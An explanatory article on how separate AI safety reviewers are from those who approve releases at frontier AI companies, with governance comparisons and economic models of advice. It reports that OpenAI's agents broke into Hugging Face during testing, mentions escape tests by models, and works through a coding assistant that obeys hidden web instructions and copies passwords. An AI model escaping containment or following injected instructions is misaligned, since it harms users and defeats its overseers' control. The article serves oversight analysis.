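# Independence of AI safety review from the authority that releases systems

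## What does it mean for safety review to be independent of the release decision?

Independence of AI safety review is the degree of separation between the people who judge whether an AI system is safe and the people who decide whether to release it. It matters most at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how these companies test their models before and after release, and notes that much of the testing still happens in-house. The same company therefore builds the system, tests it and earns money from it.

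The release authority is the person or body whose approval puts a system into use, inside or outside the company. A safety adviser assesses the system's risks and reports to the release authority. Some advisers are separate, meaning they have no responsibility for building, shipping or selling the system. Others share responsibility for the product, the schedule or the operation. People disagree about which kind gives better advice, partly because "independent" has several meanings.

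### What a release decision settles

A release decision settles whether a system goes into use, for whom and on what conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosted access (the model stays on the company's servers) among the options. It also describes the loop that risk management standards recommend, in which the developer estimates the risk, compares it with criteria set beforehand, adds protections where the risk is too high, and then estimates it again. If the risk stays too high, the developer halts the release or withdraws a system already in use.

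A reviewer starts with capability tests, which measure what the system could do if misused or through its own errors, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators then test the safeguards by giving the model harmful requests and checking whether it refuses. Specialists also try to get around its protections with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, a practice called red-teaming. Kumari explains that single questions no longer reveal enough, because a model may respond properly at first but give harmful information once the user has gradually changed the context.

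Nobody can directly measure the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The reviewer has to infer it from test results and from a view of who might misuse the system and how. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies mostly decide by capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular protections, and often omit a safety margin in case tests understate the danger or safeguards fail. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of. Much therefore depends on judgement, which an adviser's position in the company could affect.

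A company that lets its own staff use a new model has also made a release decision, even if no customer sees the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to change company code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Internal use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or outside research that might reveal a problem. It also affects later public releases, since companies use their best models to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research,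 internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

The law on internal deployment is less settled. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that California requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but Kwon and Casper note that the statute provides no independent way to verify them. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the word "deploy" could cover more than public release, yet it concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. If a system is released internally first, a review that begins only as the public launch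 approaches may come weeks after that release.

### Assessing, advising, vetoing and auditing

Assessing means running tests, or examining other people's tests, and forming a view of the risk. Advising means recommending a course of action to the release authority. A veto is the power to stop a release. An audit is a retrospective check of whether the review was sound and whether the company followed its own rules.

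In practice, companies divide the four powers among different bodies, though people often speak of "oversight" as if one body held them all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a group of internal leaders makes recommendations, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group's recommendations can include approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Where leadership can reject recommendations, it can also override advice against releasing a system.

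A safety body that can veto any release is part of the release authority, so it is not quite accurate to call it independent of the release decision, even if it is independent of the product team. It is also a poor auditor of that decision. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) holds that auditors protect their independence by staying out of management decisions and not vouching for activities they were recently responsible for. If one safety body held every power, someone else would therefore have to check its work.

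### Independent in what respect?

Most discussions of independence start with who appoints and dismisses the reviewers, because an adviser whom the head of product can remove has an obvious reason to be cautious about criticizing a release. Outside assessors can face a similar problem. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the outside teams that assess it.

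Control over pay and budget also affects an adviser's independence, though less visibly than control over appointment and dismissal. An adviser may be safe from dismissal and still depend on the product division for a bonus, or for the staff, computing power and days of testing that a serious assessment needs. For internal auditing, The IIA has the board of directors hire and fire the chief auditor, approve the audit plan and provide the resources for it. Appointment, dismissal, pay and budget arrangements together make up the adviser's reporting line.

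Independence of information is the ability to find things out without relying on the people under review. An adviser who sees only a product team's slides depends on that team, even if someone else hired the adviser. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, a critic of OpenAI's programme for outside assessors, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that their access to employees is narrow. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance.

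Independence also requires independent judgement, which formal structure cannot guarantee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence even an audit team that formally reports to the board. He calls this capture, meaning that reviewers come to serve the interests of the people they review. Conversely, a stubborn engineer on the product team may reach her own conclusions without any formal protection.

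These forms of independence can conflict. A reviewer on the product team usually has the best information but the least protection, while an outsider with a secure contract may spend the first month learning what to ask.

### The three lines model

Many large companies outside AI, especially banks, organise these roles with the three lines model. People in the first line make and deliver the product and have the basic responsibility for managing its risks. The second line consists of risk specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their work properly. At an AI company, the engineers and product managers who build and ship a model would be in the first line, and a separate safety adviser would normally be in the second.

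Schuett explains why a board might want both the second and third lines. Part-time directors depend on what executives tell them, and executives may say what the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer, from the second line, reports how large the risks are, and the chief auditor, from the third, tells the board how far to trust that report.

The model requires less separation than its name suggests. The IIA allows companies to combine the first and second lines, even in one person, so an adviser who shares responsibility for the decision is compatible with it. Companies may also have second-line leaders report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require this. Even then, the institute says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their advice is part of how management decides. Only the auditors are fully independent, and they must stay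 out of the decision to remain so.

### Five tests of disciplined advice

Independence is worth having only if it improves the reviewers' advice. Their advice is disciplined when they make calibrated judgments, record them before the decision, disclose dissent, stay steady under pressure and weigh the downsides of delay. Someone with access to a company's files could check each of these.

An adviser is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If outsiders break the safeguards of two out of ten models within thirty days of release, an adviser who said 20% every time scores 0.16. One who said 0% every time scores 0.20, and one who said 90% every time scores 0.65, so the measure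 penalises overestimating the risk as well as underestimating it.

Scoring advisers' forecasts is difficult for two reasons. First, catastrophes are too rare to score, so advisers have to forecast nearer events, such as broken safeguards or the results of later tests. Schuett similarly suggests that auditors could use early evaluations to predict later ones, which would help decision-makers learn how far to trust the results. Second, nobody can observe what would have happened if a cancelled release had gone ahead, so the record covers only the systems that were released.

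Scoring forecasts also requires numbers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its scale. That may have been a sensible basis for precaution, but the statement is consistent with a probability of either 5% or 80%. Ziosi and colleagues warn, however, that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A range with a stated reason is probably better for most forecasts.

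A dated document that the adviser can no longer edit is evidence that the advice was recorded before the decision. The date matters because anyone can write a convincing rationale once they know the decision. Risk management standards already call for companies to record and review the results of their assessments.

Openness about dissent is harder to judge from the final paper alone. An observer could ask each assessor separately for a probability and compare the spread with what the release authority received. If twenty recommendations in a row were unanimous while the individual estimates ranged from 2% to 40%, somebody removed the disagreement before it reached the authority.

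Comparing drafts of a safety review from before and after the company fixed a launch date can show whether the reviewers held steady under pressure. Advice should change when the evidence does. A review fails this check if it goes from "serious" to "manageable" in the week of the announcement with no new test in between, or if it becomes harsher overnight because a newspaper ran an alarming story.

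To avoid always asking for more testing, a good adviser explains what another two weeks would reveal, what result would change the recommendation, and what users and the company would lose by waiting. An observer can later count how often the extra tests changed anything. The losses from waiting have to be weighed against the harm from releasing too early. Schuett thinks an internal audit might have delayed OpenAI's GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months the company spent on safety work. He argues that such a delay could still benefit the developer, and points to the $100 billion in market value Google's parent company lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

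### One release under three arrangements

Suppose a company plans to release a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands on a customer's computer. Testers plant hidden instructions on web pages, and in 12 of 400 attempts the assistant obeys them and copies the customer's passwords. Engineers add a filter, and the number of successful attacks falls to 1 in 400. The launch is on Thursday, and the head of product decides whether to release the assistant.

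Suppose the reviewer works inside the product team. She knows that the engineers tuned the filter on the same 400 attacks, so the second figure overstates how well it works. On Monday she can propose that the team ship without browsing, and her colleagues may well agree, because she understands the product and has helped them before. But the head of product sets her pay and has promised the release date. If she drops the point, there may be no record that she raised it.

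If the reviewer is instead a separate adviser, she receives the test report on Monday and may not think to ask which attacks the engineers used for tuning. If she finds out, she has less to lose by writing it down. She recommends launching without browsing, and estimates the chance of a reported password theft within thirty days at 15% with browsing and 2% without it. The head of product can override her, but an auditor can later read her dated recommendation.

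If her group has a veto, the same paper stops the launch until the group is satisfied, so nobody can ignore her. But she must now decide whether keeping the company's launch date justifies a 15% chance of theft, and everyone who wants to launch on time will press her instead of the head of product. They may contest her threshold, or argue that a "limited preview" is not a release and so falls outside her remit.

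Meanwhile, the company's own engineers may have used the assistant for a month, with browsing enabled, on machines that store many company passwords. Unless staff use required its own approval, none of the three arrangements applied to that internal release.

### The two claims

Defenders of separation hold that advisers must be free to give unwelcome advice. Schuett argues that in AI companies, the people who evaluate a model during its development are often the people who build it, have strong incentives to ship, and may play down a worrying result "consciously or not". A pause is extremely costly, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. They can reach that conclusion without lying, by repeatedly interpreting ambiguous results generously. Schuett also cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention.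 These studies support separation less than they appear to, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and because auditing a company is different from advising on a particular release.

Defenders of shared responsibility hold that an adviser needs to be informed, heeded and answerable for the result. They argue that someone who works on the system learns things that reports leave out, such as which test was rushed and which fix is fragile. Colleagues confide in her and act on her advice because she will share the consequences. A separate adviser attracts blame for an accident she missed but very little for a useful product she held back, so she risks little by being cautious. Some who favour separation accept parts of this case. Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, that staff may resist people who look for flaws in their work, and that few candidates know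 both auditing and AI. The IIA insists that an auditor's independence "does not imply isolation".

The two camps disagree mostly about a factual question, which is why advice goes wrong. Defenders of separation think the more common cause is that the adviser has a reason to shade her advice, while defenders of shared responsibility think it is that she doesn't know enough and nobody listens to her. If the defenders of separation are right, advisers who share responsibility should soften their drafts as launch dates approach, without new evidence to explain the change. If the defenders of shared responsibility are right, separate advisers should have worse Brier scores and ask for more tests that change nothing, and the release authority should override them more often. Both patterns could occur in the same company.

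## Who reviews and who decides at the leading AI companies?

At the leading AI companies, executives usually decide whether to release a model, on the advice of people who work for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body outside management. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no stake in the company elects directors but does not decide whether individual models are released. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published policies that keep the decision inside the company.

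### OpenAI's advisers and managers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards at two levels of ability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

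According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI's safety framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding how a capability could lead to harm, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough. Senior leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The group's members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, so at least some probably have other work that a delayed release would affect.

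Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, as *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reported. He could therefore decline to reappoint an adviser whose recommendations he disliked. A fixed term gives some protection, but a year is short compared with the time it takes to develop and release a model.

It has become harder to tell who does the testing that the advisory group relies on. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary of the 2023 policy, describes a dedicated Preparedness team that supported the group. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead and carry out the framework's technical strategy, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). According to Goryachev's blog post *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved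 Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Goryachev writes that OpenAI moved the work into other groups five months after it hired the team's leader from Anthropic. These details deserve some caution because they come from a secondhand account. If they are right, the testers' independence now depends on what else their new groups do, because a tester whose manager also has to finish training the model on time has less protection than one whose manager only runs tests.

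### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent board oversight committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

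The committee gained firmer legal backing when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation has more control than a 26% stake would normally give it, because it also holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.

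The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity. Both offices let the plan go ahead in exchange for commitments, several of which concern release decisions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require protections "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee is therefore part of the release authority, since it can block a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework and won the approval of the advisory group and management.

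The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. An approval right would be stronger than a power to halt, because a release would wait until the committee agreed, rather than going ahead unless its members noticed a problem and acted in time. The word "effective" makes it unclear which of the two OpenAI has agreed to. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contractual language or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. If managers wanted staff to start using a new model before testing was finished, they might call that a security decision, which needs the committee, or a matter of research scheduling, which might not.

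Under another undertaking, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This removes a legal excuse for putting profit first, but it would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so a director who wants an early launch for commercial reasons can usually argue that people will benefit from having the product sooner.

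### Who sits on the committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which is legally separate from the company's board, but the same people have filled most of the seats on both. The undertakings therefore bar the committee's chair from being a director of the company. Kolter, the chair, can still attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors.

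The other members had no such separation for most of the first year. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two directors the Foundation had added since the restructuring joined both boards, and they run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

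OpenAI had agreed to add, within a year, at least one more director who served only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appears to have met that condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. The Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In his government job, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

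Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee's technical judgement, since he can question an evaluation without relying on OpenAI's staff to explain it. His knowledge of the company as a former employee also helps him do this, although some critics may think he is too close to it. But he is one part-time director, and he has to judge models built by a company with thousands of employees.

### How the committee has used its powers

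The best public evidence of what the committee has done is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain recounts that Kolter testified the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information or data before a final review had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

The testimony shows that the committee has affected release dates, but its strength is harder to judge because OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to cost the company much and the committee has yet to face a serious disagreement. Kolter also used the word "requested", although the undertakings give the committee the power to require a halt.

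The committee also seems to have few people working for it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired for its grant-making. Without staff, the members depend on managers to tell them which problems deserve their attention. The Foundation could probably change this, because the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

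A power to halt releases is also less useful when the danger arises before release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so there was no public release for the committee to stop. The committee's remit also includes safety practices during development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

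The undertakings could also change. The Foundation controls the company only while it keeps its special shares, and its board can give them up. OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, which gives the state time to respond but not a veto. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, and the company did not respond.

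### Staged reviews and safety cases

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has moved some of its safety review to earlier points in a model's development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but it calls that an "aspirational north star". A safety case is harder to build for a model than for an aircraft or a nuclear plant because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

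By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The evidence needed for its staged safety reviews changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it cannot yet trust the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Once employees start using the model for practical work, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on the systems that monitor it.

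OpenAI has been less clear about who makes the judgements at each stage. The November post attributes them to an unspecified "we", and adds that they "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. On a strict reading, a model could advance without the group reviewing it.

The loose wording may be sensible, because OpenAI tests many versions of its models and sending every minor one to a panel of senior leaders would waste their time. But if the team that wants to advance a model decides which versions are minor, it also decides whether it will face a challenge. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the conditions under which the group must review a model.

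The Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter, because OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025 when the coalition's report came out in September 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that the document predates the restructuring and so omits both the Foundation's separation from the company and the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also promised to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but it classed Astra as Critical for cyber capability before doing so. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

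In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet Californian and European law. It described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation". Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework a weaker version of the older one. The newer framework applies mostly to models released outside the company, and it omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes to comply with the state's law, so the more demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework may be harder for a regulator to enforce.

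In November 2026, California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI contests the allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. In the same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

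### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, created the executive post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version adopted in October 2024, staff wrote up their test results in a capability report and sent it to this officer and the chief executive. The two made the final decision. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

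The officer was therefore a decision-maker as well as an adviser. He also oversaw compliance with the policy and received staff reports of possible violations, so he could have to examine a complaint about his own decision. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan is a clear example of a shared-responsibility adviser. He understands the models as well as anyone, and colleagues would find him hard to ignore, but he also helps lead the research that produces the models.

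Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the product. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust's main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

Under this arrangement, the trustees are independent in a different way from OpenAI's committee. They have no management role and nothing to gain from a launch, but they cannot stop a particular model. If they objected to a release, they could complain to the directors and, over the following months, elect different ones. OpenAI's committee could halt a release the same day, although most of its members have also served on the company's board.

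Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The current version relies on roadmaps for future safety work and on published Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Outsiders can compare the dated judgements in these reports with later events, which is one requirement of disciplined advice. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and a single agreed text may not show how much the people who produced it disagreed.

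### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the procedure in industries that use safety cases. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the developers prepare a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. In 2025 the company extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The framework does not specify who appoints the members of the governance body or whether senior executives can overrule it.

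Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, staff send their assessment of a model's capabilities and safeguards, with a recommendation, to the executives responsible for AI governance, who decide whether to approve deployment. Microsoft's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the process. This resembles the three lines model, although a general power to audit a process does not guarantee that auditors with the right skills have examined it.

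Under Meta's 2025 framework, reviewers from several disciplines, along with the research and product teams, may examine the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more testing or require stronger protections. The product team helps supply the evidence, and the framework gives the reviewers no separate reporting line. xAI's 2025 framework describes even less of the procedure. It provides for "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but it does not establish a separate adviser to challenge them or a body that must approve each release.

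### How outside raters scored the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It gives each company a percentage score on 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and includes a reason for every score. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Broader ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also cover company practices beyond the written policies.

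The median company scored 20% on governance, but a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the largest in the study; the gap for risk analysis was 22 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance arrangements from older industries but must still invent some of the methods for measuring AI risk. If so, companies cannot easily blame weak governance on the immature science of measuring AI risk.

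The companies scored lowest on the roles that would give a safety adviser some independence from the product. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Across all criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

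Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and often left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. OpenAI's later statement that determinations "may be reviewed" uses similarly noncommittal language.

These scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document, and the raters acknowledge that actual practice may differ. A company can score zero for a safeguard it has but describes elsewhere, as OpenAI does for its committee's power to halt releases. Scoring was also partly subjective, and it focused more on whether a commitment was present than on whether it was good. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its scores describe an earlier version.

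The scores show how much separation the companies have promised, but not whether separation improves the safety advice. The raters, who include Siméon Campos, took their benchmark from an earlier framework by Campos and others. That benchmark treats independent oversight as good practice, so a company that deliberately kept its safety advisers inside product teams, because it thought they would learn more there, would lose points even if their advice turned out to be excellent.

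The table compares the main reviewers on the kinds of independence that a company can write into its rules. The entries for Anthropic's officer and trust are based on the decision procedure in the 2024 policy.

| Company and reviewer | Appointment and dismissal | Staff and budget | Information | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive appointed members under the 2023 framework | Company | Direct access as company leaders | Recommends; leadership can reject |
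| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs | Chair attends company board meetings and receives board information | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | No special protection in the policy | Company | Direct access as an executive | Decides with the chief executive |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Outside the policy | Receives the decision and capability report before release | No veto; elects directors |
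| Google DeepMind: governance body | Unspecified | Company | Developers' safety case | Must find the safety case adequate |
| Microsoft: AI governance executives | Management | Company | Staff assessments and recommendation | Approve or refuse |
| Meta: leadership team | Management | Company | Product teams and other reviewers | Approves, or requires more work |
| xAI: risk owners | Unspecified | Company | Direct access as staff | Unspecified |

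## Why might a separate adviser give better or worse advice?

Economists have modelled advice since the early 1980s, mostly with firms, investors and legislators in mind. In a typical model, one person knows something, another decides, and the two want somewhat different things. These models show what each side has to assume in the dispute over whether AI companies should separate their safety advisers, but they can't settle it.

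### Telling the boss what he already thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains, without assuming that anyone is vain or dishonest, why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions. A firm wants its employees to investigate carefully, but it cannot observe their effort directly, so it relies on the supervisor's impression of their work. If the supervisor has looked into the same question, a careful employee should usually reach a similar answer, so the supervisor has good reason to treat agreement as a sign of effort and reward it. The employee knows this, so if she has some idea of the supervisor's opinion, she moves her report towards it.

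The reviewer of the coding assistant thinks the chance of a password theft is 15%, but the head of product has remarked over lunch that it is probably about 3%. If her bonus depends on whether he thinks her work is sound, she may write 7%. He then takes her figure as partial confirmation of his guess, although much of the agreement came from his remark.

Prendergast found that conformity tends to centralise decisions. He also found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, so that its workers have no reason to be dishonest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz disputed this second finding in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get a worker both to make the effort and to tell the truth. If they are right, a company could leave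 a safety adviser under the head of product as long as it wrote her contract well. But ordinary bonuses and promotions look more like the arrangement Prendergast described, so his result is probably the better guide to most companies today.

His argument supports taking the adviser's appraisal away from the release authority. It gives less support to separation in general, because somebody still has to appraise the adviser. A junior assessor whose department head believes that most new models are dangerous has the same incentive to find danger as the reviewer had to find safety.

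Advisers may also deceive themselves. Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, models people who care about how their future looks to them and may therefore ignore or forget bad news. He finds that this denial is contagious when it harms other people. If an engineer's colleagues are reckless, her job and shares are at greater risk, so the truth is more painful and she has more reason to ignore it. An adviser who owns stock in the company is open to this kind of denial when reviewing a launch that the stock's value depends on. Anthropic's trustees, who own no stock in the company, have less reason for it.

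### When the adviser wants more caution

An adviser who is free of her boss's opinions may also have different aims from his. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much such an adviser can convey when the decision-maker cannot check what she tells him. Economists call this cheap talk because her message affects the two of them only if he acts on it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that the adviser in effect divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. The closer her aims are to the decision-maker's, the more she can convey. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by changing their behaviour alone. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.

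*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the standard example, which is easy to apply to safety advice. The risk of a release, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The release authority chooses a level of protection *a*, ideally equal to the risk, and his loss is (*θ* − *a*)². The adviser knows *θ* and would like slightly more protection, so her loss is (*θ* + *b* − *a*)². Suppose *b* is 0.05.

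If the authority believed every figure from an adviser who wanted more protection than he did, she would report 0.45 when the risk was 0.40. He would soon learn to subtract 0.05, and she would then have a reason to add more. Exact figures become useless, but broad categories can still be informative because she could exaggerate only by reporting a higher category, which may lead to more protection than even she wants.

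When the authority hears that the risk is in a certain interval, he chooses the midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser has to be indifferent between the two midpoints, or she would misreport the cases nearby. Writing the boundaries as *θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on, this condition simplifies to:

*θ*ₙ₊₁ = 2*θ*ₙ − *θ*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b*, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. Three intervals of width *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.133 and the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth interval would not fit, since the widths would add up to more than 1.2.

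| Message | Actual risk | Protection chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The authority's expected loss is the sum of the cubed widths divided by 12, or about 0.016. With no advice, he would choose 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average. If he let the adviser decide, protection would always be 0.05 higher than he wanted, and he would lose 0.0025.

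The adviser wants more caution than the authority does, so she might exaggerate a risk but has no motive to understate one. The authority can therefore take her reassurance almost literally, but not her warnings. Her gravest warning is also her least precise, since "high" could mean a risk of 0.47 or 0.99. OpenAI's warning about Astra was similarly vague, although scientific uncertainty could also explain its wording.

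The pattern reverses for an adviser who wants less caution than the release authority, as someone responsible for the launch date might. With a gap of 0.05 in that direction, the cut points move to 0.533 and 0.867, so her warnings are more precise than her reassurances. If a product manager who is eager to ship says that a model is too dangerous, the authority learns a great deal.

Even two messages are possible only if there is room for a second interval 4*b* wider than the first. When *b* reaches 0.25, the second would fill the whole range. The authority then does best to ignore the adviser, and since he ignores her, it doesn't matter what she tells him. The same equation gives the results for other gaps:

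| Gap between their aims | Credible messages | Authority's loss with advice | Authority's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
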